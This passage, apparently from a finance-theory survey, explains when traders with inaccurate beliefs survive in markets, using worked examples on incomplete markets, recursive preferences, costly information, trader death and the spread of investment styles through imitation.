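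With logarithmic utility, today's price of a bond is the average of the prices that the two investors would each set alone, weighted by their consumption. Majumdar measures her influence by the fraction of the bond's price that comes from her part of this average, which he calls her valuation weight. The ratio of her part to the other investor's is

(her consumption ÷ his consumption) × *e*^(−*G*)

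where *G* is the sum of her errors about growth between now and the date of payment, with overestimates counted as positive. Pessimism makes *G* negative and raises her valuation weight. Someone who expects hard times places a high value on a certain payment in the future, so she would pay more for the bond.

In Majumdar's main example, the inaccurate investor has 5 percent of consumption today and underestimates growth by 3.4 percentage points. Her error shrinks with the square root of time, to 0.6 points after 30 years. Her squared errors still add up without limit, so her share of consumption eventually goes to zero. Yet her weight in today's bond valuations rises with maturity, from 5.8 percent for a 10-year bond to 6.7 percent for a 30-year bond, and approaches 100 percent for bonds that pay in the extremely distant future.

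These limits are too remote to matter to bond traders. Her valuation weight reaches one half only for a bond that pays in about 2,000 years. Her share of consumption falls even more slowly, and on a typical path she would still have about 4 percent by then. She raises the price of a bond that pays in 30 years by 1.8 percent and lowers its annual yield by 0.06 percentage points.

If her errors alternate regularly between optimism and pessimism, net disagreement keeps rising and falling. Majumdar gives an example with a 20-year cycle and errors of up to 4.5 percentage points in each direction. Her share of consumption again goes to zero. Today, when she has 5 percent of consumption, her valuation weight moves between about 4.4 and 5.7 percent as bond maturity increases, without converging. The yield on very long bonds does converge to what it would be without her, because a yield spreads the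 effect of her errors over the whole life of the bond. A normal long-term yield therefore doesn't prove that only accurate beliefs affect the price.

But this cyclical investor loses her influence along with her wealth. Net disagreement between any two dates stays within fixed limits, so her valuation weight shrinks with her share of consumption. By contrast, if an investor's pessimism never reverses, her beliefs still dominate the price of bonds that pay far enough in the future, however small her share of consumption becomes.

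## Market conditions under which inaccurate traders survive

The theorem that markets drive out inaccurate traders relies on assumptions that real economies often violate. When those assumptions fail, accurate traders may be unable to place the bets that would ruin inaccurate ones, or a trader with mistaken beliefs may save so much because of them that her wealth grows faster than that of more accurate traders.

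### When traders can't bet on everything

Blume and Easley say the literature overlooked the simplest argument for the survival of noise traders, that accurate traders may have no way to bet against them. In their example, Owen and Pia live off their savings and can buy only one asset, which doubles their money every period. Owen knows this, but Pia is sure that it will triple hers, and she never changes her mind.

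Both have a coefficient of relative risk aversion of ½ and a discount factor of about 0.35. People with these preferences save one eighth of their wealth multiplied by the return they expect, so Owen saves 2/8 and Pia saves 3/8. They earn the same return, so Pia's wealth grows by half relative to Owen's every period. If they are equally rich at date 1, Owen has 16 percent of their combined wealth at date 5 and 2.5 percent at date 10. (The payoffs printed in the chapter don't produce returns of 2 and 3, but the wealth shares follow from those returns.)

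Owen can't profit by selling the asset short, because it would double his money and he wants to own it. He and Pia disagree only about whether a state in which the asset pays more will occur. He would gladly sell her a claim that pays only in that state, and she would give up nearly everything for it, but nobody trades such a claim. Blume and Easley report that in a more complicated version with less extreme beliefs, adding the missing claims makes the optimist vanish.

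One weakness of the example is that Pia's wealth also shrinks by a quarter each period, even though she outlasts Owen. If both traders had a discount factor of 0.41 and the asset still doubled their money, her wealth would hold steady while his shrank by a third each period.

The result also depends on how people respond to high expected returns. Owen and Pia save more when they expect a higher return because their coefficient is below 1. With logarithmic utility, they would save the same fraction and their wealth would grow at the same rate. With a coefficient of 2, Pia would spend more because she expects to be richer, and her wealth would shrink by 18 percent per period relative to Owen's. Most economists think that real investors have a coefficient above 1. If so, pessimists would save more than accurate traders, and their wealth would grow faster.

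Missing markets alone therefore don't drive out an accurate trader. If she has logarithmic utility and lives off her wealth, she saves a fixed fraction of it and chooses the available portfolio with the highest expected logarithm of return. No equally patient trader with logarithmic utility can drive her out, even if the market offers only a few assets, though she may be unable to drive out anyone else.

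### Beliefs that a market never tests

Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, show how this can happen. Suppose a season can be dry, rainy or snowy, but the market sells only a claim that pays if it is dry and a claim that pays if it is either rainy or snowy. A trader could think snow is ten times as likely as rain when the two are equally likely. If she is right about the combined probability of rain and snow, and both affect her income equally, she buys exactly what Ada would buy, so her error can't lose her any money.

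In a complete market, only one set of beliefs fits a trader's choices at given prices, but when there are fewer assets than states, many sets can fit. Coury and Sciubba prove that some of the beliefs that fit a surviving trader's choices never converge to the truth. So we can't infer from her survival that her beliefs are right, although an economist who cares only about prices can reply that her errors do no harm if they don't affect her trades.

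Their second result answers this reply with an inaccurate trader who survives and does affect prices. An example with Ada and Dan shows how. Suppose a dry season cuts everyone's income from 1 to 0.8, and the only asset is a bond that pays 1 next season. With logarithmic utility, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1 after a wet season and 1.25 after a dry one. Ada has a discount factor of 0.95 and knows that 40 percent of seasons are dry. If this season is wet, she values the bond at

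0.95 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.25) = 1.045

Dan thinks half of all seasons are dry and has a discount factor of only 0.929. He values it at

0.929 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.25) = 1.045

They also agree after a dry season, when both value the bond a fifth lower. Dan's impatience makes him want to borrow, but his pessimism makes him want to save for bad times, and the two cancel. He and Ada never trade, so both live off their incomes. In a complete market, his consumption would fall by about 4 percent per season relative to hers. If he learned the truth, he would value the bond at 1.022 after a wet season and try to borrow, so the price would fall and he might not survive.

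This example is fragile because Dan's discount factor has to match his error exactly. Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay found a less fragile counterexample in 2006. In their model, people can trade only money and one risky asset. Blume and Easley report that the market typically drives somebody out, but that beliefs don't determine whom. In one example, it drives out a patient trader with correct beliefs.

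### Income that traders can't gamble away

The original theorem also assumes that Dan keeps his promise to give Ada nearly all his future income. Real lenders can't rely on such promises, because courts won't enforce a contract that signs away a lifetime of wages. If Dan can bet only what he already owns, he can lose his savings, but he still gets next season's income and can consume part of it. Borovička notes that limits on trade can let inaccurate traders survive if those limits prevent them from placing their mistaken bets.

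Rieger (2018), in *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, studied a market in which people must post collateral to borrow. In the numerical results, traders without rational expectations survive. But the model also uses recursive preferences, which can allow inaccurate traders to survive even with no limit on borrowing, so the result doesn't show how much the collateral rule contributes to their survival.

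Defenders of the hypothesis can argue that missing markets are temporary. Pia would pay a great deal for the claim she wants, so someone has a reason to sell it, and exchanges keep adding contracts. This argument is reasonable for shares and commodities but weaker for wages or the fortunes of a small firm, because someone insured against losing her job has less reason to keep it. In 2008, Blume and Easley knew of no general result showing which missing markets let noise traders survive.

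### When risk and time are separate

In most of the models so far, a single coefficient determines both how much a trader dislikes risk and how willing she is to postpone consumption. Economists measure this willingness with the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is higher for people who shift more consumption into the future when the return on saving rises. Under ordinary expected utility, this elasticity always equals 1 divided by the coefficient of risk aversion. With recursive (Epstein–Zin) preferences, the two can vary independently.

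Borovička analyzed survival under these preferences in a 2020 article. Suppose Milo and Nora now consume continuously, have the same recursive preferences and trade in a complete market. Total consumption grows with a volatility of 2 percent a year. Milo knows its average growth rate, and Nora overestimates it by half a percentage point.

The outcome depends on how fast each trader's wealth grows when one of them is nearly broke. The richer trader then holds nearly all the wealth and sets prices, while the poorer one trades at those prices. If Nora's wealth grows faster than Milo's when she is nearly broke, she is certain to survive. If Milo's wealth also grows faster than Nora's when he is nearly broke, both survive.

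Let *k* be Nora's error divided by the volatility (here 0.25), *σ* the volatility, *γ* the coefficient of risk aversion and *ψ* the elasticity. When Nora is nearly broke, the logarithm of her wealth grows faster than Milo's by an average of

*kσ* − (*k*/*γ*)(*σ* + *k*/(2*γ*)) + (*ψ* − 1)(*kσ* + *k*²/(2*γ*))

per year. The first term is the reward for holding more of the risky asset. The second is the cost of a more volatile portfolio, which slows compound growth. The third comes from saving. Nora expects high returns on her portfolio, and if *ψ* is above 1, she saves more to take advantage of them. If *ψ* is below 1, she spends more because she expects to be rich.

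With a risk aversion of 5 and an elasticity of 1.5, these are the poorer trader's gains and losses relative to the richer one, in percentage points per year:

| | Nora nearly broke | Milo nearly broke |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer trader's position in the risky asset | 350% of wealth | −150% (sold short) |
| Average return from that position | +0.500 | +0.750 |
| Cost of volatility | −0.225 | −0.025 |
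| Saving | +0.563 | +0.063 |
| Total | +0.838 | +0.788 |

Milo and Nora both survive because each recovers when poor. Milo recovers because Nora's optimism makes the risky asset too expensive when she is rich, and he profits by selling it short. If they had ordinary preferences with the same risk aversion, their elasticity would be only 0.2. Nora would then spend so much in anticipation of high returns that she would fall behind by 0.625 points a year when poor, and she would vanish.

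QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, an online lecture on the article, derives a rule from these calculations. The two totals add up to *k*² × (*ψ* − 1/*γ*)/*γ*, so they can both be positive only if the elasticity *ψ* is greater than 1/*γ*. If *ψ* is less than 1/*γ*, both can be negative, and then the trader who gets ahead early may end up with all the wealth.

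With an elasticity of about 1.5 and the same error and volatility, the outcome depends on risk aversion as follows:

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.39 | Either may dominate, depending on luck |
| 0.39 to 1.47 | Milo dominates |
| 1.47 to 10.7 | Both survive |
| Above 10.7 | Nora dominates |

Highly risk-averse traders bet less on their disagreements, but they earn a large reward for bearing risk, which favors the optimist. Nora doesn't need an elasticity above 1 to avoid extinction. At 0.5, she survives or dominates if risk aversion is above 9.56. An equally large pessimistic error is much harder to survive, requiring an elasticity of about 2 or more and risk aversion below 6.25.

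Even with very large errors, she can "outsave" her extinction, as Borovička puts it. As *k* grows, the loss from volatility approaches *k*²/(2*γ*²) and the gain from saving approaches (*ψ* − 1)*k*²/(2*γ*). Both grow with the square of the error, so their ratio stays the same. An extremely inaccurate trader therefore survives alongside an accurate one if the elasticity is above 1 + 1/*γ* (1.2 in this example), but she no longer dominates.

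Dindo (2019), in *Survival in Speculative Markets*, reached a similar conclusion for a broader class of complete markets, in which traders may also differ in preferences. Dindo replaces discount factors and beliefs with "effective" ones, which describe how traders divide consumption over time and across states. With recursive preferences, the accurate trader may vanish, or disagreement may last forever. Small changes in beliefs, risk preferences or total consumption don't overturn these results. Dindo finds that neither outcome occurs when recursive preferences reduce to expected utility.

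Borovička considers the required preferences realistic because many economists use them to explain asset returns. This is limited evidence, because those economists often chose the parameters to make a model fit market prices while assuming that everyone's beliefs were correct. If inaccurate traders affect prices, the estimates may be wrong. Nora also has to borrow two and a half times her wealth when she is nearly broke, which few lenders would allow. A defender of the hypothesis can also point out that she survives by consuming less of her wealth, so her error still leaves her worse off.

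With recursive preferences, the conditions under which inaccurate traders survive don't depend on the economy's growth rate. They can hold even if total consumption is perfectly predictable, as long as traders can bet on some other event whose probability they disagree about.

### When the economy grows

Growth does matter under ordinary preferences if traders' coefficients differ. Without the elimination theorem's ceiling on total consumption, marginal utility falls as the economy grows, and it falls faster for a trader with a higher coefficient. Blume and Easley show that this adds a term to the survival index, which becomes

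log discount factor − relative entropy − coefficient × growth rate

where the growth rate is the average change in the logarithm of total consumption.

Suppose total consumption in the weather market grows by 3 percent a season, wet or dry. Ada and Dan both have a discount factor of 0.95, but Ada's coefficient is 2 and Dan's is 1. Their indices are

Ada: −0.0513 − 0 − 2 × 0.0296 = −0.1105

Dan: −0.0513 − 0.0201 − 0.0296 = −0.1010

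Dan wins, and the price of a wet claim goes to 0.50. Any growth above about 2 percent a season would be enough for this to happen. If the economy shrank, a higher coefficient would be an advantage.

Ada loses share because she expects to be richer later and wants to enjoy some of that wealth now. Caution about risk is not the cause, since there is no aggregate risk here, and Blume and Easley point out that the same thing would happen in an economy without any uncertainty. Her consumption still grows by about 2.5 percent a season in the long run, while the total grows by 3 percent.

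This undermines the hypothesis only if inaccurate traders have lower coefficients than accurate ones, and nobody has shown that they usually do. If everyone has the same coefficient, the growth term is also the same, and accuracy again determines who survives.

### When risk aversion has no ceiling

In *Market selection*, Kogan and colleagues asked how far this last result extends. Their traders have the same preferences and differ only in their beliefs, and total consumption can grow without limit. They found that inaccurate traders vanish and lose their influence on prices if either total consumption or relative risk aversion stays below some fixed limit. If neither does, an inaccurate trader may keep her share.

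As Ada's forecasts prove better than Dan's, the ratio of his marginal utility to hers has to grow. How far apart this pushes their consumption depends on how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises. With logarithmic utility, Ada typically consumes more than 500 million times as much as Dan after 1,000 seasons. If instead each extra unit of consumption lowers a person's marginal utility by about 10 percent, however rich she is, the same difference in forecasting requires Ada to consume only about 200 units more than Dan. If total consumption started at 100 units and grew by 2 percent a season, it would be about 40 billion units after 1,000 seasons, so their shares would be practically equal. Dan would also permanently influence prices, keeping the price of a wet claim at 0.55, halfway between their beliefs.

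This utility function is hard to believe, because after 1,000 seasons Ada's coefficient of relative risk aversion would be about 2 billion, and she would refuse almost any gamble involving a noticeable fraction of her wealth. Kogan and colleagues stress that the hypothesis can fail for preferences very close to the standard kind, in which the coefficient is constant. But a coefficient that changes with wealth does not make the hypothesis fail if it stays below some limit, which seems reasonable to expect of real people.

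Habits could make high risk aversion more plausible. Someone used to an expensive life may fear even a small loss if it would push her below her usual standard of living. Kogan and colleagues extend their conditions to people with such habits and to people who compare their consumption with their neighbors'. Survival still depends on whether risk aversion grows quickly enough to offset the growing disagreement.

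The conditions for influencing prices differ from those for surviving. An inaccurate trader's share of consumption can shrink to almost nothing and still fluctuate, and she affects prices through those fluctuations. Suppose her share rises by 0.01 percentage points at the accurate trader's expense. If his risk aversion is 5, his marginal utility rises by only about 0.05 percent, and prices hardly move. If his risk aversion is 10,000, his marginal utility rises to about 2.7 times its previous level. So when risk aversion has no upper limit, a trader can still move prices even as her share shrinks toward zero.

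Kogan and colleagues use a strict definition of influence. They compare changes in the prices of claims on single events over a fixed period with the changes that would occur if everyone shared the accurate trader's beliefs. They acknowledge that an inaccurate trader who has no influence by this definition may still affect the prices of some long-lived assets.

### When luck beats skill

The theorem also assumes a finite number of traders. *Market selection in large economies* gives an example with infinitely many traders in which those with correct beliefs vanish, yet prices become accurate.

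An urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Each period, somebody draws a ball at random and returns it along with another of the same color. Traders bet on the color of the next ball. Skilled traders can see what is in the urn, so they know the true probability of drawing red. After *t* draws, of which *k* were red, that probability is (*k* + 1)/(*t* + 2). Fred uses the same formula to make his forecasts, so although he lost to better-informed traders in the weather market, he would be perfectly accurate here.

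The unskilled traders never look at the urn or learn from the draws. Each believes that the chance of drawing red is fixed, and together their beliefs cover every value between 0 and 1. They are all wrong, because the chance changes with every draw. But as the urn fills, each new ball changes the proportion of red less, and the proportion settles down. It could settle at any value, and some unskilled trader will have believed in that value from the start.

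If everyone has a coefficient of relative risk aversion below 1, the unskilled group takes all the wealth in the long run, and most of it goes to traders whose beliefs happen to be very close to the final proportion. The group gets rich because each member is sure that the market has mispriced the claims, expects high returns, and therefore saves more. Skilled traders expect no such profits, so they save less. If everyone has logarithmic utility, both groups survive. If everyone's coefficient is above 1, the skilled group dominates.

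Prices become accurate whichever group wins. The lucky traders eventually set prices, and by then their fixed belief is practically the same as the true probability. Massari proves this for claims that pay off in the next period. Economists usually use the hypothesis to justify assuming that prices are right, and that assumption still holds here even though the market fails to reward skill.

Nothing so striking happens in a finite market, but something close to it can. Suppose there are 100 traders with different fixed beliefs, and chance picks one of these beliefs to be true. Another 100 traders know how the choice was made and learn from the results by Bayes' rule. The groups start with equal consumption. By Massari's formula, the second group's final share depends on everyone's coefficient of relative risk aversion:

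| Coefficient | Final share of the 100 traders who learn |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 91% |

In the first case, one lucky trader goes from 0.5 percent of total consumption to 99 percent.

Massari also proves that correct traders can be driven out for certain only if three conditions hold. The market must contain a continuous range of beliefs, the traders with those beliefs must have a coefficient of at most 1, and the true probabilities must themselves be drawn at random from a continuous range. If the chance of red were fixed at 0.6 rather than drawn at random, skilled traders would survive. The required coefficient is again below what most economists think realistic. But the finite example is a reason not to take a very rich trader's record as proof of skill, even if her forecasts have been excellent.

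### When information is private or costly

The models so far give everyone the same facts, and traders disagree because they interpret them differently. In real markets, some people know things that others don't. Better information should be an advantage, but prices can reveal it to other traders. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices reveal everything informed traders know, there is no benefit in being informed.

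George Mailath and Alvaro Sandroni studied the case in which prices reveal only part of this information. Their 2003 model has traders with logarithmic utility who receive signals of different quality, and noise traders who make prices harder to interpret. Better-informed traders drive out the others under some conditions, but survival also depends on the amount of noise. Blume and Easley describe the model as a very elaborate example and said in 2008 that nobody had yet done better.

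Information may also cost money. In a 2005 model by Emanuela Sciubba, informed traders pay for their information, and uninformed traders don't vanish. A variation on the weather market shows one way this can happen. Suppose the chance of a wet season is 0.8 in half of all seasons and 0.4 in the other half. Rosa pays 5 percent of her wealth each season for a forecast that tells her which chance applies. Ada pays nothing and knows only that the average chance is 0.6.

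While Rosa is poor and Ada bets on the average, the price of a wet claim is close to 0.60. The forecast adds 0.086 per season to the growth of Rosa's log wealth relative to Ada's, and the fee subtracts 0.051, so Rosa gains on Ada. But once Rosa owns nearly everything, the price is close to 0.80 or 0.40, depending on the forecast. Ada can now ignore her own estimate and buy equal numbers of wet and dry claims. This keeps her share of the payoffs constant whatever the weather, and she doesn't pay the fee. Rosa can't drive Ada out because she then loses 0.051 per season relative to Ada.

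Ada survives only because she knows that the price contains information she lacks. If she continued to bet on 0.6, Rosa would keep gaining 0.035 per season after the fee and would eventually take everything. Costly information therefore protects a trader who holds the market but not one who is sure of a wrong forecast.

Costly information is probably the most realistic of these conditions, because traders nearly always have to pay for good information. The costs may matter less for a large fund, which might spend much less than 5 percent of its wealth on research, and a smaller share as it grows. But its advantage also shrinks as it grows, because its own trades move prices closer to what its research implies.

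Learning from prices is also harder than the example suggests. In a season when Rosa's forecast is 0.8, the price is 0.62 if she has 10 percent of the wealth and 0.70 if she has half, assuming that Ada bets on the average. Ada therefore has to know Rosa's share of the wealth to work out what Rosa knows. Blume and Easley raise this problem for traders in general and ask what would happen if some of them read prices in a way that would be correct only if everyone else did the same. They don't know whether such traders would drive out the rest. In earlier work on learning, they found that a market already close to the equilibrium with correct expectations tends to return to it, but one that starts further away may end up somewhere very different.

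## How long elimination takes and who replaces the losers

Even when every condition for elimination holds, the theorems only describe what happens eventually. Dan needed about 228 seasons to fall to 1 percent of the wealth, a typical loss-averse investor still had 41 percent after a century, and Hal, who was wrong by a single percentage point, could stay ahead of Fred for 20,000 seasons. Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, argues that an equilibrium matters only if people reach it within a realistic time. He compares this to diamond, which should turn into graphite but does so too slowly for anyone to notice. Meanwhile, traders retire and die, and new ones arrive with their own mistakes.

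### A century or more

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied a market in which some investors know the economy's average growth rate and others persistently misjudge it. Each has a constant coefficient of relative risk aversion, and their trading determines prices. An investor survives only if nobody has a better survival index, which depends on accuracy, patience and risk aversion. Yan gives the index the opposite sign, so in his version the lowest one wins. In the form used here, where the highest wins, it is

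−discount rate − ½ × (error ÷ volatility)² − coefficient × growth rate

The first term is the logarithm of the discount factor. The second is the relative entropy for a trader who always misjudges growth by the same amount, and the third is the growth term from the previous section.

If investors have the same preferences, only the second term differs between them, and those with incorrect beliefs vanish. But Yan's calibrations showed that the process is "excessively slow". Milo and Nora can show why. Suppose they have the same ordinary preferences and start with equal consumption, and total consumption has a volatility of 2 percent a year. Milo knows its average growth rate and Nora doesn't. (The numbers are for illustration and are not Yan's.)

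| Nora's error, in points a year | Years until Milo typically consumes 99 times as much, if both have risk aversion 1 | The same, if both have risk aversion 3 | Chance that Nora is ahead after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 919 | 2,757 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 147 | 441 | 19% |
| 1.0 | 37 | 110 | 4% |

Nora loses slowly because her mistake is hard to detect. A statistician who estimates average growth from 50 years of data has a standard error of about 0.28 points, so Nora's half-point error is less than two standard errors. With logarithmic utility, traders' shares of wealth change as probabilities do under Bayes' rule, so wealth can't move to Milo faster than the evidence allows. An error of a full point is much easier to detect, and at low risk aversion Nora would lose nearly all her wealth within a working life.

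Yan also found that an inaccurate investor can come to dominate the market if preferences differ even slightly. Suppose Nora's error is 0.2 points, both have a discount rate of 2 percent, and the logarithm of total consumption grows by 0.02 a year. Milo has a coefficient of 3 and Nora has one of 2.7. Their indices are

Milo: −0.02 − 0 − 3 × 0.02 = −0.080

Nora: −0.02 − 0.005 − 2.7 × 0.02 = −0.079

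Nora wins, because a relative entropy of 0.005 is so small that a slight difference in preferences outweighs it. Nobody could measure real people's risk aversion accurately enough to rule out such a difference. But because the indices are so close, her victory would be even slower than her defeat. She would need more than 10,000 years to go from half of total consumption to 99 percent.

### Why more bets speed it up

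Unlike Nora, who can be wrong about only one thing, real investors can be wrong about hundreds of companies at once, and each mistake costs them money.

When bets are independent, their relative entropies add up. At one bet a year, Dan's 228 seasons take 228 years. If he and Ada bet each year on twelve towns with unrelated weather, and he makes the same mistake about each, he loses 0.24 a year in log wealth relative to her instead of 0.0201. She then becomes 99 times as rich as he is in 19 years. With 250 such bets a year, that takes about 11 months.

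Extra bets make a trader lose faster only if they are about different things. Nora wouldn't lose any faster by trading every month instead of every year. Her error about one month's growth is a twelfth of her error about a year's, while monthly volatility is smaller only by a factor of the square root of twelve. She therefore loses a twelfth as much in a month as in a year, and her total loss over the year is the same.

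Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, studied investors who misjudge the expected returns of many assets. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) describes their work as an extension of Yan's model. In their calibration, an investor who is wrong about expected returns by 20 percent loses almost 95 percent of his wealth and consumption in about 25 years. They estimated the welfare cost at about 40 percent of the economy's total wealth. Earlier studies with a single asset found only modest losses.

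A simple calculation gives a similar speed. Suppose a stock has an expected return of 10 percent a year and a volatility of 30 percent, and an investor with logarithmic utility misjudges the expected return by 2 percentage points. Her log wealth falls behind an accurate investor's by half the square of 2/30, or 0.0022, a year. At that rate, her wealth would take about 1,350 years to fall 95 percent below the accurate investor's. If she made the same error on 54 such stocks that moved independently, it would take about 25 years.

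However, this investor makes very large bets. Her mistake leads her to hold too much or too little of each stock by 22 percent of her wealth, which adds up to 12 times her wealth over 54 stocks. Few brokers would lend a private investor that much. If her misplaced holdings could total no more than her wealth and were spread evenly over the 54 stocks, she would take about 3,600 years to fall 95 percent behind. If she misplaced the same amount in a single stock, she would take 67 years. More assets speed up selection only if she can make an additional bet for each additional mistake. If the total she can misplace is fixed, spreading it over more stocks reduces her losses. The fast elimination therefore seems more relevant to a hedge fund that borrows heavily than to a household with a few shares.

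### When traders die

A career lasts perhaps 40 years, so most people with Nora's half-point error would leave the market before it ruined them. What happens next depends on who gets their money and what those people believe.

*Young, Old, Conservative, and Bold* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2007) models an economy in which everyone faces the same constant risk of death. People of two types are continually born, all with no financial wealth and the same future earnings. Insurance companies pay people an income while they live and collect all their wealth when they die. One type's wealth may grow faster on average, but neither type ever dominates, because no group can accumulate wealth forever and each new generation brings new earnings to both types.

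Gârleanu and Panageas's types share the same beliefs and differ in risk aversion and in willingness to postpone consumption, but the same reasoning applies to differences in beliefs. In a simpler arrangement than theirs, suppose 2 percent of traders die each year, half of the newcomers think like Milo and half like Nora, and each newcomer starts with the average wealth. With an error of half a point and logarithmic utility, Nora's type loses 0.031 a year in log wealth relative to Milo's. New arrivals make up for this loss, on average, when her type has about 23 percent of the wealth. Luck moves her type's share around that level, but the share never settles at zero.

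If the inaccurate newcomers are like Dan and make twelve independent bets a year, inaccurate traders' share of wealth settles at about 4 percent. The price of a wet claim is then about 0.596 instead of 0.60. So inaccurate traders can survive forever in such a market without distorting prices much. How much wealth they keep depends on how fast they lose it compared with how fast new ones arrive.

Inheritance weakens the position of irrational investors, since rich parents leave their money to children who may think as they do. In *Can irrational investors survive in the long run?*, Condie and Phillips (2016) model generations that inherit wealth and can also inherit their parents' type, rational or irrational. If children are always the same type as their parents, each family behaves like a single trader who lives forever, and the results for such traders apply. If even a small fraction of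 children differ in type from their parents, irrational investors always keep some share of the wealth.

That share can be very small. Suppose a generation lasts 25 years and 1 percent of each type's wealth goes to children of the other type. On a typical path, Nora's type would then start each generation with about 2 percent of the wealth. The 1 percent that comes from Milo's descendants keeps her type from vanishing, but it has lost most of the wealth it would have passed on. Condie and Phillips conclude that economists need to know how parents transmit mistaken beliefs before they can predict long-run prices. How often parents pass on these beliefs matters as much as whether they do, and the theory doesn't specify how often that happens.

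### Newborns who bet on public opinion

In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality* (2023), Bouchaud and the economist Roger Farmer present a model in which people die, new beliefs appear, and no outside truth determines which beliefs are right. Toda (2026) describes the model and corrects its numbers in a comment on the paper.

Each week, a public event either happens or doesn't, with a probability equal to the population's average belief. Everyone then shifts their belief slightly toward the latest result, which gets a weight of about 2 percent in the published calibration, while the old belief gets the rest. Traders live for 50 years on average. When one dies, a newborn replaces them, with a belief drawn at random between 0 and 1.

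As in the weather market, the price is the average belief weighted by wealth, but the true probability is the average belief with each person counted equally. When the two averages differ, wealth moves toward people whose beliefs are closer to the equally weighted average.

Disagreement would disappear if no traders died. Everyone sees the same events, so the gap between any two traders' beliefs halves about every 35 weeks, but newborn traders keep opening new gaps. Bouchaud and Farmer also considered traders who live forever and learn from past events with a standard statistical method, and found that disagreement among these traders vanishes.

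Most fortunes are made or lost in a newborn trader's first few years, before her belief has caught up with everyone else's. Suppose the price and the true probability both stay close to 0.5. A newborn who starts with a belief of 0.6 typically loses about 40 percent of her wealth by the time her belief is as accurate as other traders'. One who starts at 0.9 typically keeps less than a ten-thousandth of hers.

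Bouchaud and Farmer reported that this process produces about as much inequality as real economies have. Their Gini coefficient was 0.7, on a scale from 0 if everyone has the same wealth to nearly 1 if one person has it all. The median trader had 39 percent of the average wealth. Toda found that their program had averaged each "dynasty's" wealth over 250 dates before measuring inequality. A dynasty is the series of traders who occupy one place in the population. Averaging a rich trader with the poor one who later replaces her hides much of the inequality that exists at any moment.

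In the same simulation of a million traders, the Gini coefficient at the final date was 0.883 and the median trader had about half a percent of the average wealth. Toda also rejected the argument about how wealth is distributed among the very rich. Bouchaud and Farmer had matched the Pareto exponent, a measure of this distribution, to real data at 1.4, but their own approximations give 1.04 and 1.00 at the parameters they used. The approximations also describe a different process.

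The comment does not change the central mechanism. Death and random new beliefs can still sustain disagreement indefinitely, and trading on that disagreement still makes people very unequal. The correction means that selection is harsher at any given date than the original figures suggested, although the population always includes some people with bad forecasts.

The corrected figures don't match real wealth data, and one reason may be how the model treats wages. Its measure of wealth includes the value of future income, and everybody in the model has the same future income. A trader with almost no wealth by this measure has promised away nearly all her future earnings. If the model let losers break such promises, as bankruptcy law does, they would keep considerably more.

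### How losing styles spread

Traders who copy the losers' style of investing can also replace them, without anyone dying. A style then survives if it attracts followers, whether or not it makes them rich.

*Social contagion and the survival of diverse investment styles* (Hirshleifer, Lo and Zhang, 2023) models investors who each choose once between two styles. Each investor has a "philosophy", defined as the probability of choosing the first style, so two investors with the same philosophy may choose different styles. Investors then pass on their philosophies, and those with higher returns win more converts.

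For example, suppose the number of converts is proportional to the return. Each follower of the first style leaves 1.6 followers after a wet season and 0.4 after a dry one, and the second style does the reverse. Because 60 percent of seasons are wet, the first style leaves 1.12 followers on average and the second only 0.88. But if everyone with a given philosophy picks the first style, each dry season wipes out most of them, and their number typically shrinks by about 8 percent a season. If two thirds pick the first style and one third the second, their number typically grows by about 2 percent a season, faster than under any other split. The second style loses followers on average, but it persists because it limits the philosophy's losses in dry seasons.

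None of this protects individual investors, and those who happen to pick the second style have a worse bet. Hirshleifer and colleagues compare such a philosophy to a virus that spreads at its host's expense. They also find that conformity, a preference for what other people are already doing, slows the elimination of weaker philosophies. A taste for novelty has the opposite effect and makes the long-run mix of philosophies more diverse.

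People also hear more about successes than failures. In Han, Hirshleifer and Walden (2018), *Social Transmission Bias and Investor Behavior*, investors are more likely to talk about a strategy after a high return, and listeners are more likely to adopt it. Suppose doubling a gain doubles both the chance that someone mentions it and the chance that a listener is persuaded, so that it wins four times as many converts. A safe strategy always gains 1 percent, while a risky one gains 1.8 percent half the time and nothing otherwise. The risky strategy earns less on average but wins 62 percent more converts, because a 1.8 percent gain wins 3.24 times as many as a 1 percent gain and occurs half the time. This is a better reason for newcomers to copy noise traders than the one De Long and his colleagues offered, because it requires only that listeners hear a biased sample of stories, not that they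 mistake risk for skill.

### When each type does better by being rare

Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, an October 2026 paper, asks when imitation and flows of capital preserve a mixture of disciplined traders and traders who rely on emotion or rules of thumb. Each group grows at a rate that depends on how common the other is. In the paper's main numerical example, the rates are

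disciplined: 1 + share of rule-of-thumb traders − 0.4

rule-of-thumb: 1 + 0.6 × share of disciplined traders

The 0.4 is the extra cost of trading with discipline, such as research and technology. Disciplined traders do well when there are many mistakes to exploit, while rule-of-thumb traders do well when many disciplined ones keep prices close to fair and make it easy to buy and sell. The rates are equal when 37.5 percent of traders are disciplined, and the market moves toward that mixture from any starting mix that includes both types.

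More generally, both types persist if each grows faster than the other when it is rare. If each grows more slowly when it is rare, the mixture becomes a tipping point, and whichever type starts above its share in that mixture takes over.

Zhang applies this to algorithms and AI, which make disciplined trading cheaper. If the extra cost in the example fell from 0.4 to zero, the disciplined share would rise to 62.5 percent. Rule-of-thumb traders would disappear only if disciplined trading cost at least 0.6 less than rule-of-thumb trading. Zhang adds that if many traders relied on similar data and models, crowding could turn a stable mixture into a tipping point.

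The result depends on Zhang's assumption that disciplined traders help the others, which fails in the weather market. Ada's lead over Dan in log wealth rises there by 0.0201 per season however they divide the wealth, so neither does better relative to the other by being rare, and Dan's share of the wealth shrinks toward zero. The assumption did hold in the market with a costly forecast, where Ada could read Rosa's information in the price, and both survived. Whether it holds in real markets remains open, since the paper has no model of prices and no data.

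### Money and numbers

The shares in these models do not all measure the same thing.

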